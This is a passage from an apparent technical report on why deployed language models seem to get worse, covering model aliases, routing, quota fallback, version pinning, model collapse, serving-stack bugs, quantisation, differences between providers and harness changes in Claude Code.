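Users can also move to different weights without choosing to if they call a model by an alias, a name that the provider can point at a new version at any time. Names that look alike can follow different rules, as the following examples from late 2025 and 2026 show.

| Name | What it refers to | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | The newest dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | When Anthropic issues another dated version |
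| `claude-sonnet-4-6` | One fixed version | Never, though Anthropic will eventually retire it |
| `chat-latest` | The Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses | Regularly |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google's newest Flash model | At every new Flash release, after two weeks' notice by email |

According to Anthropic, a model name without a date, such as `claude-sonnet-4-6`, does not always lead to the latest model, though people commonly think it does. That was a reasonable reading of its older names, before Anthropic changed the rule with the 4.6 generation. Some aliases leave developers no fixed version to fall back on. OpenAI's *chat-latest* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version of a model, but the only snapshot it lists is `chat-latest` itself.

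Model names in a consumer product are even less precise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that "GPT-6" in the menu means GPT-6 Sol for most effort levels and GPT-6 Astra for the "Pro" level. Users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. The same page listed GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for the free plan, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 7, 2026 listed GPT-6 Luna, so a free user checking which model was answering could find two different official answers.

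The model can also change partway through a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4, depending on which GPT-5.1 model they had used. A user who returned to a long-running project would have received replies from a different model, even though the conversation history was unchanged.

**Routing** sends requests made under one model name to different models. OpenAI described GPT-5, introduced in August 2025, as a single system that switches between models automatically. It also routed sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to its slower reasoning models. In October, it updated GPT-5 Instant to handle these parts as well as the reasoning models did, and began sending them to Instant so that users would get help sooner. The rules have kept changing. During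 the GPT-6 rollout, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that the Instant setting would not switch to a higher thinking level on its own, even if they asked it to "think harder", but that ChatGPT could still switch for safety reasons.

An organisation's administrator can also affect routing. Under an earlier 2026 arrangement for business customers, OpenAI let administrators redirect reasoning requests from the automatic setting to a smaller model, Thinking mini, though employees could still select the full model by hand.

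**Quota fallback** switches a user to another model after a certain amount of use. For a time in 2026, OpenAI allowed subscribers on the Plus and Go plans 160 messages with GPT-5.5 every three hours, then moved their chats to a mini version until the limit reset. A heavy user's answers could get worse and then improve again within a few hours. Under the GPT-6 rules, subscribers on the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. In March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for GPT-5.4 Thinking but left it out of the model menu, so paying users could not select it and compare the two.

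Like routing, quota fallback is a deployment-level cause of decline. The label users see stays the same, as it does when an alias moves to new weights, although an outside test can sometimes reveal the swap.

### What pinning a version guarantees

A developer can avoid moving aliases by pinning, which means requesting a specific version by its full identifier. Pinning prevents the sudden regressions described above because the provider promises not to change the weights behind that identifier. It also lets the developer test a successor and adjust the prompts before switching. Badagi and colleagues warn that a system that passes its tests today may fail tomorrow because the provider has quietly updated the model. This is a real risk with an alias, but updating a pinned Claude model in this way would break Anthropic's stated policy.

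However, pinning a model version fixes only its weights, so changes elsewhere in the system can still alter the output. Pinning also works only while the provider keeps that version available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* warns that OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and that it could have to retire any model earlier because of safety or legal compliance concerns. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

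What happens when a model is retired varies by provider and by model. The old identifier may stop working, which the developer notices at once, or the provider may redirect it, so that the application keeps running on different weights. In mid-2026, Google advised developers to use a specific stable model for most production applications, adding that stable models "usually don't change". It made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, it deprecated the model and began routing requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It redirected Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same day.

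A developer who followed Google's advice and did not read the changelog would have switched to Gemini 3.8 Flash without testing it, though the new model may well be better for most of these applications. A safer check is to regularly compare the version a program requests with the provider's current list of deprecations.

### Model collapse

Many people fear that new versions will get steadily worse because the internet is filling up with text from older models. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for a decline over successive generations of models that each train on earlier models' output.

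The basic mechanism is a loss of rare cases. A finite sample from a model will miss some of the unusual things the model can produce. The next model, trained on that sample, will treat them as rarer still or never learn them. In the simplest example, someone estimates the mean and variance of a bell curve from $M$ samples, draws $M$ new samples from the estimated curve, and repeats. With the standard maximum-likelihood estimate, the expected variance after $n$ generations is

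$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2] = \sigma_0^2 \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^n.$$

With 100 samples per generation, only about 37% of the original variance remains, on average, after 100 generations. The curve narrows around its centre, and its extremes disappear.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed a similar effect in language models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small model, on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text it generated, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was minor when each generation's training data included 10% of the original text.

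The main experiment replaced the original data completely at every step, which is not how developers usually build a training set. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when each generation's output is added to the existing data instead. For linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable, they compared the test error $E_n$ after $n$ generations with the error $E_1$ of the first model:

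$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = n E_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

If each new batch of data replaces the earlier ones, the error grows without limit, but if the batches accumulate, it never exceeds 1.64 times the original error, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total and adds less error than the one before. In experiments, small language models and models that generate images and molecular structures also got worse with replacement but not with accumulation.

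This result depends on keeping the real data, and it does not make synthetic data harmless. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed in another simplified setting that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and of poorer quality, adding more data eventually stops helping, even when the share is small. This limits future progress but does not mean that each model will be worse than the last. Researchers use "collapse" for both outcomes, which has caused much confusion. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counted eight definitions in the research literature, some of which conflict.

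The kind of synthetic text also matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand language models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. Training on web pages that another model rephrased caused no decline at the scales they considered, and mixing about one third rephrased text with two thirds ordinary text could speed up training considerably. But textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch produced some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The study covered only one round of training on synthetic text, so we can't infer from it what ten rounds would do.

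There is no documented case of a deployed model getting worse through model collapse. Developers already train on earlier models' output deliberately. OpenAI did so with the example replies for GPT-4o, and its account of the sycophancy failure does not list those replies as a cause. Developers can also filter synthetic text, check generated code by running it, and keep the old version in service if a new one is worse. A mild form of collapse could still go unnoticed, since a model might lose rare facts or unusual writing styles while its average scores continue to rise. Collapse cannot explain why a model with fixed weights seems worse than it did last month, because it can only occur when a new version is trained.

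## Faults in the hardware and software that run the model

Faults in the serving stack can also make a model with fixed weights perform worse. In the best-documented case, three separate bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives their causes and dates. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, once the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

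Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, so a bug can affect only some of a model's users.

### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic had set up some servers for an upcoming version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. On August 5, a routing error began sending some ordinary, short requests to those servers, which gave worse answers. Anthropic does not explain why servers set up for long inputs did worse on short ones. At first the error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

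Some users were affected much more than these percentages indicate, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of the messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the router chooses a server independently for each message, about 330 people get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If it keeps each user on the same server, 8 people get 50 bad answers each and the other 992 get none.

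About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server. The error was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and took about two weeks to bring it to every platform.

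### Tokens that should almost never appear

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its own API. A feature meant to speed up the computation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. (OpenAI later found a sampling fault of its own while it was investigating complaints about Codex.)

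Anthropic does not say how often the wrong tokens appeared, but even a rare fault can affect many answers because the risk accumulates with each token. If a fault independently affects each token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it will affect $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%, of 1,000-token answers. For a coding agent that writes 20,000 tokens per session, it will affect about 86% of sessions.

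One wrong token doesn't always ruin an answer. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

### The workaround that hid a compiler bug

The third bug was in the step that selects the next token. Claude's serving stack uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then draws from those. This requires ranking the tokens by probability, which is slow to do exactly on TPUs because the probabilities are spread across many chips. Anthropic therefore used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the $k$ most probable tokens but may make mistakes among the least probable of those $k$.

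Those mistakes should not matter. But because of a bug in XLA, the compiler that turns programs into instructions for the TPU, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. Suppose that three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. If the first one disappears, the stack rescales the other two so that they add up to 1:

$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.60, \qquad \frac{0.04}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.40.$$

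A token that should appear 6% of the time now appears 60% of the time, and the token the model strongly favoured can't appear at all. Lowering the temperature would not help, because at a temperature of zero the stack would output the second-best token every time the fault occurred.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The servers calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the compiler ran some operations in a more precise 32-bit format to save time. Two operations could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped. The engineers added a workaround for the zero-temperature case.

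In August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to remove the precision mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround, which had been masking the compiler bug as well. That bug then began to affect users. The new code went live on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates).

The bug was hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior changed with unrelated factors such as which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on September 12, after user reports consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution. It also switched to exact top-k, which took much less computation than it once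 had, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Before these deployments, Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. None of these connected the complaints with the changes that caused them. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production servers. One software engineer, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, thought this was the wrong emphasis and criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The criticism fits the third bug best, because a test that compared approximate top-k with an exact calculation could have caught a missing top token directly, but only at a batch size that triggered the bug.

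### Rounding and batch size

The mismatch in precision did harm because two operations rounded the same numbers differently. All language models use rounded arithmetic, and the result depends on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230 + 4, it rounds 1234 to 1230, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1230 and rounds 1238 to 1240.

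Real formats keep more digits, but a model does billions of such additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

The order of additions changes with the size of the batch, which is the number of requests a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the chip can give each sum to a single core when the batch is large, but doing so with a small batch would leave some cores idle. The software therefore splits each sum in a small batch among several cores and adds the partial results, which changes the rounding. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are sending requests.

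An AI developer asked an open-weight Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, where the model should always give the same answer. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the engineers made the software add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

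Rounding can change a model's scores as well as its wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always taking the most probable token. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points in bf16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The competition has only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three questions, and on a larger set of mathematics problems the standard deviation was about 1 point. Reasoning models seem especially sensitive because they write long chains of thought, and their two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied.

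Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to parallel threads on the chip finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it, pointing out that a GPU gives exactly the same result every time it repeats a matrix multiplication on the same data. The lab's account is more convincing for ordinary servers, since keeping the order of additions the same across batch sizes removed all the variation in the Feynman test.

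Rounding differences mostly add noise. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, switched off individual speed optimisations in several serving programs and found none that consistently raised or lowered scores. One was prefix caching, which reuses the computation for text that a server has already processed. Turning it off raised one model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, by 3.5 points in one program and lowered it by 0.5 points in another. The test has 198 questions, so these are net changes of seven questions and one question. Rounding can therefore explain why a prompt that worked yesterday fails today, but it is unlikely to explain answers that get steadily worse over weeks.

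### Quantisation

In quantisation, the provider deliberately rounds the model's weights to store them with fewer bits each, so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster and more cheaply. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and half that at 8. If a format can only store multiples of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Quantisation after training is a deployment-level cause of decline, because the server runs a rounded copy of the trained weights and the provider can undo the change by loading the originals.

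Easy tests can miss the loss. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints that serve gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Six used an 8-bit format and 13 used a 16-bit format. The 8-bit group scored 5.5 points lower on a set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME competition, but quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. A customer who ran only the quick tests would not have detected the cheaper 8-bit endpoints' lower accuracy in mathematics.

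These figures warrant some caution because the endpoints belong to different companies and may differ in more than numerical precision. The paper's largest accuracy gap is also 12.5 points in the abstract but 9.5 in the detailed results. A better test of quantisation would run one model on one server at both precisions.

### One model, many providers

Anyone may run an open-weight model, so customers can often choose among a dozen or more companies that offer it under the same name. A customer who switches providers, or uses a routing service that switches providers for them, gets the same model on a different serving stack. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists context windows, safety filters and quantisation among the differences between providers.

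Software defaults alone can make a large difference. Pape and colleagues ran five open-weight models in six programs with the same prompts and the same type of GPU. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test in the reference program, but 61.9% in Ollama, a program often used to run models on personal computers. Many of the scores were close, however, and Qwen3 30B varied by only 0.09 points on GSM8K.

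Pape and colleagues traced much of this gap to two hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start marker to the prompt, even with the setting that should have left the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less probable if it has already appeared. This hurts in mathematics, where a solution has to repeat the numbers in the problem. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7.

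Commercial providers make similar mistakes. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, ran gpt-oss-120B on the 2025 AIME competition 32 times with each of several providers. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces the median scores from August 15 and from an update five days later:

| Provider | August 15 | August 20 |
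|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Azure's low score came from an old version of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. This version ignored the reasoning effort customers asked for and ran every request at medium. A customer who paid for a high-effort answer would have received a somewhat worse one with no error message. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to match the leaders. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its result.

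The research group Epoch AI found even wider gaps between providers. Its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation in test results, especially for open models. On GPQA, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after up to three retries as wrong answers, so some of the worst scores reflect rate limits or answers cut off early rather than weaker reasoning. Epoch AI also found that providers ran the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so early customers may see a new model improve over its first weeks with no change to its weights.

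### Moonshot's tests of its vendors

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, considered the differences between vendors serious enough to build a test for them. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) states that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across vendors and that customers have no easy way to check. The original test focuses on tool calls. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, it sends a fixed set of prompts to a vendor and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures whether the vendor's copy calls a tool for the same prompts as the official one, and whether the calls are correctly formatted.

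An engineer who ran this test on vLLM got 218 successful tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's API. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces the shortfall to three faults in how the software prepared prompts and read replies:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the user's text instead of answering it. This caused most of the failures.
- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a data structure, and the text of that structure ended up in the prompt.
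- The model sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly different format from the official one, and vLLM then threw the whole call away.

After repairs, mostly to the model's prompt template, the number of successful calls rose to about 1,000, but more than 300 still failed. In some of these, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. This fault comes from the model's weights, but users of Moonshot's own API don't see it because a component there stops the model from naming any tool that isn't in the current request.

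Moonshot later extended the test. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the complaints about an earlier model came from customers or vendors using the wrong sampling settings, so the company now enforces a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode. Moonshot still found other differences at many of the vendors it tested. The new version has six checks, including one that uses the AIME competition because its very long answers reveal quantisation damage and memory bugs that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is more than most customers would devote to checking a supplier. Moonshot competes with these vendors to sell access to Kimi and so gains if they look unreliable, but it has published the test, and the vLLM engineer's results support its main point.

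### What outsiders can check

Many users suspect that providers quietly weaken their models at busy times to save computing power. Anthropic denied this in its postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

The denial is about deliberate choices, but load can still affect quality by accident, and it probably did in August 2025. A load-balancing change sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and batch size normally depends on how busy a server is. Users who suspected deliberate degradation because answers were worse at certain hours could have been seeing a real but accidental pattern.

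Outsiders can look for signs of these faults by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the scores, but they need many prompts. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of missing it. Sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same servers, could also keep a tester away from the faulty servers altogether.

For open-weight models, an outsider can also run the original weights and compare their output with the provider's. Even then, a difference does not prove that the provider is cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a statistical test for swapped models, stresses that honest providers choose their own temperatures, penalties and default prompts, usually without documenting them. Of the 37 endpoints it examined, 10 used weights of about 4 bits, added a system prompt or ignored the customer's temperature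 setting.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can compare the service only with its own past behaviour. They can't see which server answered a request, what precision the model ran at or how large the batch was. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each response, so that customers could at least see when the serving software had changed. Public status pages are less useful for this. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, but in its first notice it did not give a cause or make clear whether the answers were worse or only slower.

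Anthropic's detailed account of its own bugs makes the denial more credible, but no outside test can confirm it. The denial also does not rule out other trade-offs between quality and speed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code to reduce delays, although the company's own tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks at the lower setting.

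## Approved changes to prompts, settings and agent software

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Staff tested the new setting, accepted a small loss of quality in exchange for speed, and told users about the change. Over the next six weeks, the company shipped two more changes that passed its reviews but made the product worse. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem of all three.

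The three changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). None of them changed the models' weights. According to Anthropic, developers who called the same models directly through its API were not affected. If that is right, the cause must have been in the products' own settings, prompts and code.

### A lower default for reasoning effort

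Claude Code ran Opus 4.6 at high effort when the model came out in February. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used up their token allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, and it avoided the very long pauses. On March 4, the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

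At a lower effort level, an agent fixing a login test might change the failing function without opening the other files that call it. The test then passes, but something else breaks.

Tests can understate this kind of loss because many test tasks don't need the extra work. In *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, Saxton (2026) ran one mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort on a program with eight planted faults and on ten mathematics and counting problems. All 18 runs got full marks, though high effort took about half again as long on the program and a third longer on the problems. On harder tasks, scores do vary with effort. Critical Insights, a newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5 scores about 11.5% at low effort and about 31% at maximum effort on FrontierCode, a coding benchmark.

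Suppose 90% of tasks are easy enough for the agent to solve at either level, and its success rate on the other 10% falls from 30% to 20%. Its overall success rate falls from 93% to 92%, which a product team could fairly call a slight loss. But a developer who uses the agent only for the hard tasks gets a third fewer successes.

Saxton quotes guidance from Anthropic that setting effort too high can also make answers worse, because the model keeps reasoning after it has run out of evidence.

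Anthropic tried to leave the choice with users. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the team prefers not to change settings on users' behalf. It therefore announced the new default in a dialog that let people opt out, and showed the effort level the first few times they opened the program. After complaints, the team added startup notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium effort. However, Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers could not change the default in Cowork or the desktop version of Claude.

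Anthropic went back to high effort on April 7 and said that lowering it had been the wrong trade-off. Some users suspected that the company had been short of computing power, but Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied this. Outsiders can't easily check the denial, because lower effort does save computing power, but the loss of quality would have been the same whatever the motive.

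A fourth change, adaptive thinking, may also have contributed. Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.6 in early February. It lets the model adjust how much it reasons instead of giving it a fixed budget. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD who analyzed more than 6,800 coding sessions, said the decline began around February, before Anthropic lowered the default (TechRadar, *AMD AI head slams Anthropic's coding tool after months of frustration*).

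In another post, Cherny described five transcripts from a user whose sessions had sent every request at high effort. The model had written no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as the version number of a payment service's API, but it was correct on the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suggested a setting that restores the fixed budget while the team investigated. Five transcripts are too few to show how common the problem was. But the postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes, so the postmortem may not explain everything that users noticed that spring.

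### A cache change that erased the agent's reasoning

The second change was supposed to save users time and tokens. Claude's servers reuse stored computation from earlier requests in a session, but they discard it after a period of inactivity to make room for other sessions. A user who comes back after that has to wait while the server processes the whole conversation again.

On March 26, Anthropic's engineers shipped a change to reduce the amount of text the model had to process in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, then keep all new reasoning. Because of a bug, it instead had the API drop all but the latest block of reasoning on every request for the rest of the session.

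Suppose a developer leaves an agent at lunchtime and returns in the afternoon. The intended design would have deleted the morning's reasoning, but with the bug, the agent also kept losing its reasoning from the afternoon. It might decide to keep an old function because the mobile app still uses it, then delete that function a few steps later. The conversation still contained the agent's edits and commands, but not the reasons for them. If the developer sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the message counted as a new turn, and the agent lost its reasoning for the current step too.

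Users reported that Claude had become forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, which Anthropic believes was caused by the same bug. A server can reuse its stored computation only if the earlier text is unchanged, and the harness was now changing that text on every turn.

The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because it had no effect until a session had been idle for an hour, which rarely happens in a test. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to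 find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. The bug came from an interaction between the harness's context management, the API and the model's reasoning feature, so anyone reviewing only one repository would have had little chance of spotting it. The result is encouraging, but Anthropic's staff already knew about the bug when they ran the test, and they don't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

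### Two word limits in the system prompt

Opus 4.7 uses more output tokens than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the extra output makes it smarter on hard problems. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic shipped the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

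During the investigation, staff retested the prompt with a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

The postmortem does not explain how a limit on words made the code worse. A plausible reason is that an agent uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it plans to do, and everything it writes later depends on those notes. With only 25 words, it may have left out something it needed. Anthropic also says the line made the code worse in combination with other prompt changes, so it may have been less harmful by itself.

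The timing made the problem harder to recognise. People who switched to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got the new weights and the new prompt together, so they had never used that model without the word limits. If its work disappointed them, they would probably have blamed the model. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could make a fairer comparison, because only their prompt had changed. They were also the least likely to benefit from the word limits, which Anthropic had written for Opus 4.7.

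### How three changes looked like one decline

The three changes overlapped only in part:

| Period in 2026 | Medium effort by default | Reasoning lost after an idle hour | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to 9 | No, at least for some users | Yes | No |
| April 10 to 15 | No, at least for some users | No | No |
| April 16 to 19 | No, at least for some users | No | Yes |

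The exact end date of the first change is uncertain. AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut* quotes an April 7 entry in Claude Code's changelog that records a return to high effort for Team, Enterprise and API customers, and for customers of three other companies' clouds. The entry doesn't mention individual subscribers, who may have waited longer. According to Anthropic, every user had a default effort level of at least high by April 23.

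Two colleagues could therefore have had different experiences. One who had manually set the effort to high and finished each session in one sitting would have noticed nothing until April 16. Another who kept the defaults and left sessions open overnight would have had two problems at once in late March and early April. From their combined complaints, the decline would have looked vague and intermittent, with no clear starting date.

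Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. Anthropic says users made the diagnosis possible by sending reports from inside the program or posting specific, reproducible examples.

### Thirty-five releases with one fixed model

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun its tests. Ben Sghaier and colleagues could run a controlled experiment because they used an open-source harness, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. They ran the model on their own server, so no provider could change the weights or the serving stack during the study. They varied only the harness release.

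The researchers tested 35 releases, from version 0.0.10 to version 0.10.3, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The estimated time a human engineer would need is less than 15 minutes for 20 of the tasks, up to an hour for 25 and up to four hours for five. The agent had ten minutes for each task, and a task counted as solved only if the repaired program passed all its tests. They ran every task twice with each release, for a total of 3,500 runs.

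On average, the agent solved 30.5% of the tasks. Individual releases solved between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest had the best score. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest.

Part of the increase arises because the harness resends the whole conversation at every turn. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens, each turn adds $a$ tokens and the task takes $T$ turns, the model reads a total of

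$$N = TP + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}.$$

In the later releases, the first prompt was about 8% longer and the agent took about 18% more turns. The first term therefore grew by about 27% ($1.08 \times 1.18 \approx 1.27$). The second grew by about 40%, because it depends on roughly the square of the number of turns. Together they explain an increase of 27% to 40%, but the measured increase was about 70%. The rest may come from longer tool results, or from extra turns in runs that were already long. The agent used 2.7 times as many tokens on tasks it failed to solve as on those it solved, probably because it kept editing and testing without getting closer to a fix.

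In one case, token use rose 52% between two versions released a day apart, from 216,600 tokens per task in version 0.1.4 to 329,900 in version 0.1.5. (A later passage of the paper puts the increase at 139%, which doesn't fit these figures.) Both versions solved 26% of tasks, but the average number of tool calls rose from about 7 to about 11. Version 0.1.5 combined six sets of changes. After reading the code, the researchers blamed two of them, a rewrite of the code search tools and a change to how the harness presents tool results to the model. They did not test the two changes separately.

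Version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code passed every automated check. The project has more than 300 tests, but they check whether the software works, for example whether a search returns the right files. None of them measures how many tokens the agent uses to fix a bug. The researchers think the likely reason is the amount of computing such tests would need, since Qwen Code averages ten releases a week and their own experiment took several weeks of computing.

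### How much of the variation was chance

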